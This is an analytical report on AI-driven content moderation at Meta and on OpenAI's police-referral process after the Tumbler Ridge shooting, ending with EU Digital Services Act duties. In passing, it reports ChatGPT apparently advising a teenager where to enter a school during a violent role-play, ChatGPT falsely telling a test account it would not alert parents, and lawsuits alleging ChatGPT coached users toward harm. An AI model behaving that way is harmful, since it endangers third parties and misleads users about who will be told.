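The prevalence of violent content roughly tripled in 18 months, but Meta changed its labelling during that time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase is real. This category covers graphic material, while threats fall under a separate rule. The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. It rose again that summer, which Meta attributed to the labelling changes.

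The digital rights group SMEX argued that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. Meta's figures fit that explanation. EMARKETER reported that Meta took action on 5.1 million bullying posts in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.9 million a year earlier. Mistakes in the United States fell by more than 75%, but the share of removals that were wrong seems to have fallen much less, from 10–20% to about 9%. The comparison is rough because the 75% figure covers only the United States, while the 9% figure is worldwide. Still, a company can make far fewer mistakes by removing fewer posts, even if its judgment of each post hardly improves.

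Meta scaled back its scanning for violence and incitement, along with hateful conduct and bullying, according to an account by ASIS International (2026) of a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. Meta therefore relied more on user reports to find violence and incitement, a category that includes death threats. Removing less is a sensible response to errors in moderating insults, but waiting for a user report can be dangerous when the post is a death threat.

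CCDH examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). Total comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, while Meta was showing people more political posts. Per 10,000 comments, threats rose from about 8 to 14, and bullying stayed at about 71.

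Politicians did receive the reported fourfold increase in threats, but less than half of that increase remains after adjusting for the larger number of comments. Threats became more common per comment while bullying did not, and reduced scanning alone doesn't explain the difference because Meta had cut scanning for both. The researchers also used language models to sort the comments, with a reported accuracy of about 79%. Meta questioned the conclusions and said the prevalence of hate speech had stayed stable through 2025.

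### The conditions Meta set in March 2026

On 19 March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified these systems as tools built on large language models. Meta (2026) said they would catch more severe violations, a category in which it had included terrorism, and take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content. The company would rely less on the outside firms that employ many of its reviewers.

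In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta said it would move to "AI-first enforcement" only once the technology had consistently done better than the company's existing systems in all of its tests. Staff would compare each model's decisions with those of the most experienced reviewers, and each model would have to reach set accuracy benchmarks. After launch, Meta would monitor every model continuously and adjust it if its performance changed.

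These are good conditions, and stricter than anything YouTube announced in 2017. Meta also has a suitable procedure for testing a new system. Its *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which EU law requires, describes shadow running new technology before launch, with human reviewers checking its decisions on current posts. This avoids judging a model only on old examples.

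The main weakness is that Meta designs the tests, marks them and decides whether the model has passed. It promised to consult regulators, outside experts and its Oversight Board, but gave none of them a veto. Meta has not published the accuracy benchmarks. Passing "all of our tests" would be much harder if there were separate tests for suicide, threats and terrorism in each major language than if most of the tests combined many kinds of content.

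Experienced reviewers are the obvious standard for judging automated decisions about scams and nudity, because a careful person can usually tell the right answer from the post. Reviewers may not know the right answer for a threat or a message about suicide, which was already a weakness of Facebook's suicide classifier.

Meta said people would continue to write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make the most complex and serious decisions. Its two examples were making the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and reporting to law enforcement. The detailed version limited the second example to informing law enforcement "when required by law", which would leave out voluntary referrals of suicidal users to emergency services. Meta's suicide prevention page still describes reviewers making these referrals, so the omission may just be loose drafting. Even so, Meta should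 make it a firm rule that people decide on them.

Meta's promise about disabled accounts doesn't cover the removal of single posts. Users can still appeal these removals, but Meta did not promise that a person would decide the appeal. If a witness posts a video of an airstrike, one model could remove it and another could decide the appeal. Meta may also refuse appeals over terrorist content where there are "extreme safety concerns", according to the terrorism page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

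### What the published tests covered

Meta published early results with the announcement. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. A third cut user reports of impersonation by over 80% for the most impersonated celebrities. Meta also described a system that recognized a fake shopping site from its logo, prices and web address. Meta said wider testing of the system had cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

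None of these results concerns suicide, violence or terrorism. A model can identify a fake shop by checking its details, and wrongly blocking an advertisement does limited harm. The results are good evidence that the new models can handle scams, but weak evidence that they can tell whether someone is about to hurt themselves.

Meta had made a broader claim in May 2025, reporting that LLMs were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", which it did not name. In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta credited LLMs with reducing nudity on Facebook. Over the same period, violent and graphic content became more common on both apps. Meta attributed the increase to real-world events, which is plausible, but there is no sign yet in the figures that LLMs have reduced this kind of content.

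The severe categories also differed in how much they relied on reviewers before the change. The following figures, calculated from Meta's EU report, cover Facebook posts in the EU from January to June 2025. The category for dangerous individuals and organizations includes terrorist groups, and the suicide category includes eating disorders.

| Type of content | Posts removed | Share removed by automation | Restorations per 100 complaints |
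|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 16 |
| Dangerous individuals and organizations | 511,211 | 71% | 41 |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,042 | 68% | 27 |
| All posts | 23,800,120 | 81% | 35 |

Automation already carried out most removals for terrorism and suicide, but only about one in nine for threats and incitement. People still decided the rest, so the switch to LLMs could change the moderation of threats the most.

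Meta restored posts after complaints far more often in the two severe, heavily automated categories than it did for bullying. This doesn't prove that the software was worse, because people choose whether to complain and some of the restorations followed complaints made before January. But 41 restorations per 100 complaints is high for a category where a mistake may remove news or evidence, and it is a good reason for Meta to test that category separately before taking more human reviewers off it.

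### Half of the review requests by June

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that LLMs had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. Meta planned to have them handle nine out of ten for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). That is fast for a change Meta had said in March would take "the next few years". The reports don't name the content types, so it isn't clear whether suicide or terrorism is among them.

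Sources told the Financial Times that the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denied that cost was the reason and cited quality instead. Both could be true, but a company that expects to save billions has a strong incentive to find that its tests have gone well, which is a reason to have someone else check them.

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, for moderation. Hu's comparison showed that two models with similar overall accuracy can make very different mistakes, so Meta should repeat its tests after such a switch. If it compared only Gemini's decisions with those of its reviewers, it would know little about how Muse Spark handles a rare kind of threat.

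An LLM can take the place of human review by removing a post or by deciding that it is harmless. In 2025, Meta began taking items out of review queues when an LLM was highly confident that they broke no rule. Meta argued that this let reviewers spend more time on likely violations. It probably does, but clearing items this way is riskier for rare dangers than it sounds.

Suppose a queue holds 100,000 reported messages, of which 100 come from people in real danger. A model clears 60,000 messages and is right about 99.95% of them. This cuts the reviewers' workload by 60%, but the model has wrongly cleared 30 of the 100 messages from people in danger. Because reviewers don't see cleared messages, a company can find these errors only by having people recheck a random sample of them.

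### What an average can hide

Meta's main evidence for the new systems is that they make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more real violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes in full a November statement in which Meta said these results came from its "latest tests" and held "on average". The Financial Times had reported the same figures in June, so the results may have stayed the same, or Meta may not have published newer ones. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that the accounts of these tests don't explain how Meta ran them, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included.

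An average gives the most weight to the most common cases. The invented example below produces exactly Meta's two figures. Reviewers and an AI system judge the same large set of posts, and a mistake means acting on a post that breaks no rule.

| Type of content | Mistakes by reviewers | Mistakes by AI | Violations found by reviewers | Violations found by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and spam | 600 | 480 | 7,000 | 7,900 |
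| Bullying and insults | 380 | 350 | 2,900 | 3,030 |
| Suicide, threats and terrorism | 20 | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Overall, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes and finds 10% more violations. But for suicide, threats and terrorism, it makes twice as many mistakes and finds 30% fewer violations. These severe posts are so rare that they hardly affect the totals.

The AI makes 150 fewer mistakes over scams and bullying but 20 more over severe content. If one mistake over severe content does more harm than seven and a half of the others, the change does more harm than good, even before counting the 30 missed cases. A mistake that sends police to someone's home surely does that much harm.

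The real figures could just as easily hide the opposite, with LLMs doing much better than people on threats and only slightly better on scams. In March Meta reported over 60% fewer mistakes for sexual solicitation, which is a small hint that results vary a lot by category. If the 13% average includes that category and the tests are comparable, the other categories must average below 13%, and some could be worse than human review.

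An overall average can also hide how often automated moderation gets posts wrong in a particular language. In its EU report, Meta gave an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed, of 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For Facebook posts, the rate was 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German, 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. The lowest was 5.9%, in Slovenian. Every language is above the overall rate because the overall rate covers both apps and more than ordinary posts. The rates also depend on how often people complain.

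These figures describe the older systems, which covered about 80 languages. Meta says the new ones work in the languages of 98% of people online and interpret slang and cultural references better. Today's LLMs probably handle many languages much better than the old classifiers, but their performance could still vary widely between languages, and Meta has not published the new systems' error rates by language.

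Meta's worldwide precision figure has the same limitation. Staff calculate it by relabelling samples of posts that Meta has acted on. Sometimes two people check a post and a third settles any disagreement, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). Relabelling catches mistakes that nobody appealed, but Meta would need to sample posts about suicide more heavily to get a useful figure for them.

### What employees describe

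Employees told the Financial Times in June that the rollout was too fast. They said the models blocked harmless posts or hid them from other users, and that Meta's performance measures were inadequate. Heise online reports that Meta rejected the criticism.

The complaints had grown by November, when several employees spoke anonymously to The Guardian. According to Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, one described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost at least half their staff, and had tried to report problems to teams that no longer existed. Meta was letting go of full-time staff who handled complex cases as well as cheaper contractors, which is hard to reconcile with its March promise to strengthen its specialist team and leave the hardest decisions to people.

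The employees said the AI often misunderstood context, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that broke no rule. Software works so quickly that one fault can affect many people before anyone notices. For example, Meta reported that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

They also said that even staff often can't work out why a post disappeared. The new language models work alongside older classifiers, and thousands of constantly changing factors influence how the systems treat a post, as Arab 48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports. This complexity weakens the promise of continuous monitoring, because a team can see that errors have increased without being able to find the cause. Employees said it had also become much harder for users to reach anyone who could fix a mistake.

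Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Some news reports gave the 2026 figure as 657, which includes other platforms, according to Infobae. These counts don't show that all the decisions were wrong or that AI made them, and they may have risen simply because the group got better at finding incidents.

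The employees are well placed to see these problems, but there are only a few of them, and they are watching colleagues lose their jobs. Their account of widespread mistakes is also hard to reconcile with Meta's precision figures, which changed little on Facebook and improved on Instagram in the same months. Both could be accurate if the errors are concentrated in certain languages or political topics. Most of the examples in the November reports concern political posts and accounts, so they provide little evidence about moderation errors involving suicide or terrorism.

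### Automating the check on changes

Meta has also been automating part of how it checks its own changes. For years, teams of reviewers assessed new features and updates for risks to privacy, children and public safety before launch. In 2025 NPR, the American public broadcaster, obtained internal documents showing that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these reviews (*Meta plans to replace humans with AI*).

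Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements the project must meet. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those that carry new kinds of risk or whose teams ask for a human review. Previously, a project couldn't launch until human assessors had approved it.

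Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audits the automated decisions. But the documents showed it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including risks to young people and "integrity", the category that covers violent content. Decisions about products and user data in the EU would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland.

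Automating some of this work is reasonable because it frees reviewers from trivial changes, such as new button colours, to focus on dangerous ones. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told NPR that such systems could reduce duplicated work but needed human checks. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, that Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch, and that some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking.

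Expanding a moderation system is also a product change. NPR did not report that the 2026 systems went through the automated process. A project as large as the switch to LLMs would presumably get human attention, but smaller changes might not. For example, a team that stopped asking a reviewer to confirm suicide alerts could truthfully answer on a form that the rules, the model and the data had not changed, and the software might then classify the change as low-risk.

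In March, Meta said it had also begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content, and that its next reports would reflect this. The method could make measurement cheaper and allow larger samples. But if similar models remove threats and count the ones that remain, any kind of threat they don't recognize will stay on the platform and be missing from the statistics. To discover such a gap, Meta needs people to label part of the sample without seeing the model's answer.

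Meta's audits of automated approvals have a similar limit, because they can find a bad decision only after the software has made it. That delay may be acceptable when the software has approved a confusing new menu, but not when it has approved a system that can report users to the police.

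## Violent threats in ChatGPT: from account bans to police referrals

Other users can usually see a threat on Facebook and report or answer it. If someone tells ChatGPT about plans for a shooting, OpenAI, the company that runs it, may be the only one able to warn anybody, because no other users see the conversation. OpenAI bans people who use ChatGPT to threaten or plan violence, much as a social network suspends an abusive user. It rarely told the police about them in 2025, but by the summer of 2026 it was making more than two referrals a day.

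### From a flag to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's review process. Software checks what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and lists of blocked terms. Some warning signs emerge only over a long conversation or across several, so trained staff read a flagged exchange with the surrounding messages and the account's earlier activity. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.

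| What staff conclude | What follows | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk and no broken rule | Nothing | Nobody |
| The user broke the rules on violence | A ban, which the user can appeal | The user and, since July 2026, a linked parent if the user is a teenager |
| A teenager may be in acute distress | An alert | A linked parent |
| An imminent and credible risk to others | A referral | The police |

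Most cases of violent content end with an account ban. As in Facebook's suicide system, software only selects content for people to review, and the most drastic action requires the most review. The statement doesn't say who makes the final decision on a police referral, which turned out to be important.

The statement also left out the case that had made the process controversial. Harrison Dupré points out in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that OpenAI published the statement while reporters were asking it about seven lawsuits over a school shooting, and that the lawsuits became public the next day.

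### Tumbler Ridge

Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI's software flagged the account and staff reviewed it. The company banned Van Rootselaar but didn't contact the police. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in what it could see at the time.

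On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the secondary school in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, where she killed five students and a teacher and then herself. Around two dozen other people were injured.

When police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. The company's system for spotting banned users who return had missed her. Harrison Dupré adds that OpenAI's customer service had encouraged people with deactivated accounts to open new ones. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in the software that looks for violence.

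OpenAI detected the conversations on the first account eight months before the attack, and people read them, but the company responded with a ban, the standard penalty for harassment. A ban works reasonably well against someone who uses an account to insult others, because it takes the account away, but it does very little to stop someone who may be planning to shoot people. It also prevents the company from seeing what that person writes next, unless it can recognise them when they come back. The records of both accounts are still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the second account contained warnings that the software missed.

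### Who decided against a referral

About a dozen employees discussed whether to call the Canadian police, according to reports that draw on The Wall Street Journal. The Decoder says management decided against it, while Fortune (2026) attributes that decision to the group itself. The victims' families say that two employees who had reviewed the account considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

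Lawsuits from September 2026 allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that chief executive Sam Altman approved the decision. The lawyers allege this "on information and belief", meaning that they think it is true but have not yet proved it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him and that public relations plays no part in these decisions, but in his reply he did not name the person who made this one.

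Evidence of a general disagreement inside the company is stronger. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a later Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which staff used about ten cases to work out when OpenAI should contact the police. OpenAI was then making about 15 to 30 referrals a year, and its investigators wanted many more. The legal team, reportedly echoing Altman's views, wanted to give users more privacy and warned that unannounced police visits can distress young people and their families.

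In one case OpenAI employees discussed, the company had told the police about a high school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. Employees also debated a teenager in Texas who came home from school and had ChatGPT role-play the shooting of teachers and classmates, sometimes for hours. He uploaded photographs of himself with a gun, a map of the school and pictures of students he wanted to imagine killing. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and employees know of no violence by him since.

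If the families' account is right, the people who had read Van Rootselaar's conversations could take the milder action of banning her but could not refer her to the police. A second opinion is reasonable before sending police to someone's home, but it should come from someone trained to assess threats. The company should also record its reasons whenever it rejects a reviewer's recommendation. If OpenAI has such a record from June 2025, that record could settle much of this dispute.

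### A looser test

In the letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary also announced that OpenAI had already changed its referral criteria. The risk must still be imminent and credible, but the user no longer needs to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred Van Rootselaar's first account to police under the new criteria.

Few people who plan violence will tell a chatbot whom they intend to attack, how and when, so the old test, which required all three, would miss most of them. An advantage of requiring all three is that two reviewers will usually agree on whether a conversation contains them. Reviewers' judgments of whether a conversation suggests a risk of imminent violence will vary far more.

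OpenAI may have changed its criteria before the attack. O'Leary wrote that the company had worked with outside experts on them "several months ago", and the attack took place only 16 days before the letter. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). If they took effect before the attack, OpenAI had a case on file that met its new criteria, and rechecking recent bans might have led to a referral in time. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention a recheck. Any company that loosens its criteria should recheck the serious cases it has recently closed, which takes little work because staff have already read them.

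OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today is also weak evidence that the new criteria work, because it is easy to write a rule that catches a case whose outcome is already known. For a proper test, OpenAI could give reviewers a mix of old cases with the names and outcomes removed, and compare whom they would refer under the old and new criteria. OpenAI consulted mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts, which is more than many companies do, but it has not published a test of this kind.

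To illustrate the probable effect of the change, suppose that 2,000 accounts reach OpenAI's investigators and ten of them belong to people who will later attack someone.

| Test | Referrals | Future attackers referred | Future attackers missed | Mistaken referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User must state target, means and timing | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Looser judgment of risk | 200 | 8 | 2 | 192 |

The looser test finds four more attackers but also leads to 188 more mistaken referrals, or 47 for each additional attacker. Under the rule for weighing false alarms against misses, that is worthwhile if one attack does more harm than 47 mistaken police visits. Most people would probably say a school shooting does, even though such visits can go badly wrong. If police prevent only half of the attacks they hear about, there are 94 mistaken visits for each attack prevented. The real ratio could be five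 or five thousand, and OpenAI would need to know it at least roughly to say whether its new criteria are too loose or still too strict.

The incentives have also changed. In 2025, a needless referral would have left OpenAI facing an angry family, while a missed threat usually stayed unknown. Since Tumbler Ridge, a missed threat can lead to dozens of lawsuits and an apology from the chief executive. Staff now have the same reason as Facebook's reviewers to refer when in doubt, regardless of the written criteria.

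OpenAI made the change itself, and outsiders examined it only later. In April 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country's AI Safety Institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). That gave a public body a closer look at referral criteria than outsiders have had at most social networks' systems.

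### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. The Wall Street Journal's sources had put the earlier number at 15 to 30 a year, or about four to eight a quarter, so referrals have grown roughly 25 to 50 times. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI itself gave no earlier figure. More users and better detection may explain some of the growth, but surely not most of it. Referrals remain very rare, at about one per quarter for every five million of the service's more than one billion weekly users.

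OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One was about cyberstalking in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Police accused him of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. If these dates are right, he was arrested around 20 June, so his case can't be one of the 200.

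OpenAI may well have saved the boy's life. But the farmer's lawyer, who says the farmer is innocent, complains that the company handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. That complaint deserves an answer whether or not he is guilty. In a role-play, a message that reads like a plan may be answering something the chatbot proposed. OpenAI's own reviewers need the whole exchange to judge what a message means, so police who receive a referral should get it too.

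Two chosen examples can't show how often the referrals are right. OpenAI has not said how many referrals led to an arrest, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or which countries they went to. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse images in the first half of 2026 and 28 emergency requests for data from governments, but gives no figure for the company's own referrals over violence.

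Even full records would leave some of the answers uncertain, because no one can know what would have happened if OpenAI had decided differently. Gaggle can't prove how many students it saved for the same reason. OpenAI's leaders chose not to report the Texas teenager, and the quiet months since then look like evidence that they were right. If OpenAI had reported him and police had gone to his house, the same quiet months would look like a success for the policy.

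Police could help OpenAI assess its referrals by telling it whether they found a weapon, a written plan or someone writing fiction, and whether they already knew the person. To count misses, the company could check whether people charged with serious violence had accounts that it had flagged but not referred. At present it is likely to learn of a miss only when the attacker's name is in the news, as in Tumbler Ridge. Men who kill their wives seldom get that much coverage, so the company may not learn of misses in those cases.

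OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will describe how the company detects and responds to violence, with anonymised examples and supporting data. According to Rijo, OpenAI has not committed to any particular measure, so the reports could consist mostly of successful cases.

### Alerts to parents and ended chats

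Calling the police is a crude response to a teenager who may only be angry, and OpenAI has added milder ones. In September 2025 it introduced controls that let parents link their account to their teenager's and receive alerts about possible suicide or self-harm, though parents can't read the conversation. The company extended the alerts to violence in July 2026, after consulting Moonshot, a group that works to prevent online violence (OpenAI, *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, 2026).

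Signs of acute distress can trigger a self-harm alert, but OpenAI alerts a parent about violence only after deactivating the account. A teenager could therefore talk about violence for weeks without being banned, and the parent would not be told. As with Meta's alerts, the parent may be the cause of the problem. The parent may also be in danger, since Van Rootselaar's first victims were members of her own family. When a conversation suggests danger at home, alerting a parent does not replace a referral to the police.

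In October OpenAI said that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat automatically when a user seemed fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. The company may temporarily pause an account after several such endings, and it is working on alerts to parents about these pauses, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT will also give teenagers less practical information about weapons and everyone less detail about past mass attacks.

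It is sensible to end chats automatically, because a crime writer whose chat is ended by mistake can start another. Ending a chat also stops the chatbot from making matters worse, as it seems to have done in the Texas case by advising the boy where to enter the building. But an isolated person may have nowhere else to talk about their anger, so the system should offer them somewhere else to turn when it ends the chat. A reviewer should also read any chat alarming enough to be stopped. The planned alerts for pauses need particular care, because mistakenly ending several chats about one horror story could lead to a worrying message to the author's mother.

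The alerts to parents may not be reliable yet. In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media published *ChatGPT for Teens*, which describes its tests of the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had introduced for teenagers in August. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parent accounts and posed as teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. No parent account received an alert, even though the testers were explicit from the first few messages and continued the conversations for five minutes to an hour.

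Longer tests on accounts with weeks of such conversations produced four alerts. The two sent before the August launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two sent after the launch arrived within an hour, which is OpenAI's target. Neither of these later alerts gave the time of the conversation that had caused it, so a parent couldn't tell whether the danger was an hour or a day old. The organisation noted that some mental health apps for teenagers had phoned a parent within 15 minutes.

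OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and that most of the testing may have been over by then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and others had not, but it did not give the numbers, so its finding that no alerts were sent is weaker than it first appears. The wait is still a problem, because a parent who links the accounts out of immediate worry gets no alerts for about three hours. OpenAI added the requirement to its help page only after the tests.

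The wait doesn't explain an alert that came three days late. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reports that OpenAI said a technical issue may have delayed messages. Human review may add to the delay, because full-time OpenAI employees check all flagged content before the company tells a parent. The review protects teenagers from needless alerts, but it needs enough staff at night, when many of these conversations are likely to happen.

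The dedicated test didn't include violence, so it provides no direct evidence about alerts for violent chats. But it found gaps that would affect those alerts too. The alerts exist only for linked accounts, and a teenager can undo the link at any time. Testers also sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. They talked about middle school and said they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teenage version. OpenAI has since said that it strengthened its age prediction. The OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute that ran the tests, which makes bias against the company less likely.

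### Private conversations

Many people use ChatGPT as a diary, and some use it as a therapist. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian ministers threatened a law that would force companies to report more. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objected to the idea in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. He compared the chats to email and pointed out that few people would want Google to monitor their messages and report on them. The sociologist Mike Zajko added that much of what people type could suggest some kind of harm, that some of it comes from people with mental health problems, and that the police often lack the expertise to evaluate it.

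Fiction accounts for much of the difficulty, because a novelist working out how a character would plan a murder may type the same questions as a murderer. Current models can follow a story over hundreds of messages and usually recognise one, but a person with real plans can also call them a story. The Texas teenager's conversations were role-play too, and they were so alarming because of the photographs and the map.

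Referring users to the police more readily may also discourage people who want help from speaking. Someone with frightening thoughts about hurting a relative may tell a chatbot because they don't dare tell a doctor. If they learn that an employee might read the conversation and call the police, they may tell nobody. It is hard to say how common this is, because conversations that people avoid can't be counted. At the very least, the chatbot should be honest about who might be told. Common Sense Media published an exchange in which ChatGPT assured a test account that it would not contact the user's parents, although alerts were switched on.

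Solomon answered the privacy argument by saying that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake." Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies should have to report violent threats, because the only people who now look at the safety systems are those who profit from them. In California, even psychotherapists, who are bound by confidentiality, have a duty to protect someone whom a patient threatens.

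The privacy objection is persuasive against a rule that would make companies report any disturbing conversation. Police would receive so many stories, jokes and cries for help that the few real plans would be harder to find. The objection is much less persuasive once trained reviewers have read the whole conversation and believe that a particular person is likely to kill someone. By then OpenAI has scanned the messages and its staff have read them, so most of the intrusion has already happened, and not telling the police protects only what is left of the user's privacy. Geist thought OpenAI's high bar for referrals sounded "quite reasonable", but also said it shouldn't take a meeting with a minister to find out what the company's policies are. Publishing the criteria for referrals would give users fair warning without exposing anyone's chats.

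### The lawsuits

By November 2026 OpenAI and Altman faced 41 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge. Seven families of people killed or injured sued in April, and 30 people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued in September. The province of British Columbia and the local school district have also sued. The province accuses OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, and wants it to pay for a new school, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

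Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a duty like a psychotherapist's because ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. In November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all the cases. Its lawyers replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that OpenAI had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games. OpenAI can hold this position and still make hundreds of referrals, but the position means that the company regards them as voluntary and could return to its old criteria at any time.

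Other cases are mainly about what ChatGPT told people. Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. In October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. The Tumbler Ridge families accuse OpenAI of both aiding the shooting and failing to report the danger.

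The thousands of messages that Van Rootselaar exchanged with ChatGPT would help settle both. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), and the company has asked the court to keep them sealed. Publishing a killer's conversations could inspire others. But whether a careful reader in June 2025 should have seen a credible and imminent threat depends on what the messages said, and an independent expert could read them under seal and report the answer without releasing them.

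## What the law requires when moderation is automated

OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits that it had no duty to warn the police. In the European Union, many online services do have such a duty, and they must also follow rules on automated removals, error rates and appeals. Most of these rules apply only once a system is running, and under the few that apply earlier, the company judges its own plans.

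### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the Council of the EU and the European Parliament adopted in 2022, sets different rules for companies depending on what they do and how big they are. A hosting service stores what users give it, and an online platform also shows it to the public. The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them.

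| Duty | Article | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Publish accuracy and error indicators for automated moderation every year | 15 | All online intermediaries except small firms |
| Give reasons for a removal or ban, and disclose the use of software | 17 | All hosting services |
| Tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | 18 | All hosting services |
| Handle complaints without leaving the decision to software alone | 20 | Online platforms except small firms |
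| Assess risks every year, and before launching critical new functions | 34 | Only the largest services |
| Pay for an independent audit every year | 37 | Only the largest services |
| Maintain an independent compliance function | 41 | Only the largest services |
| Report error indicators twice a year and by language | 42 | Only the largest services |

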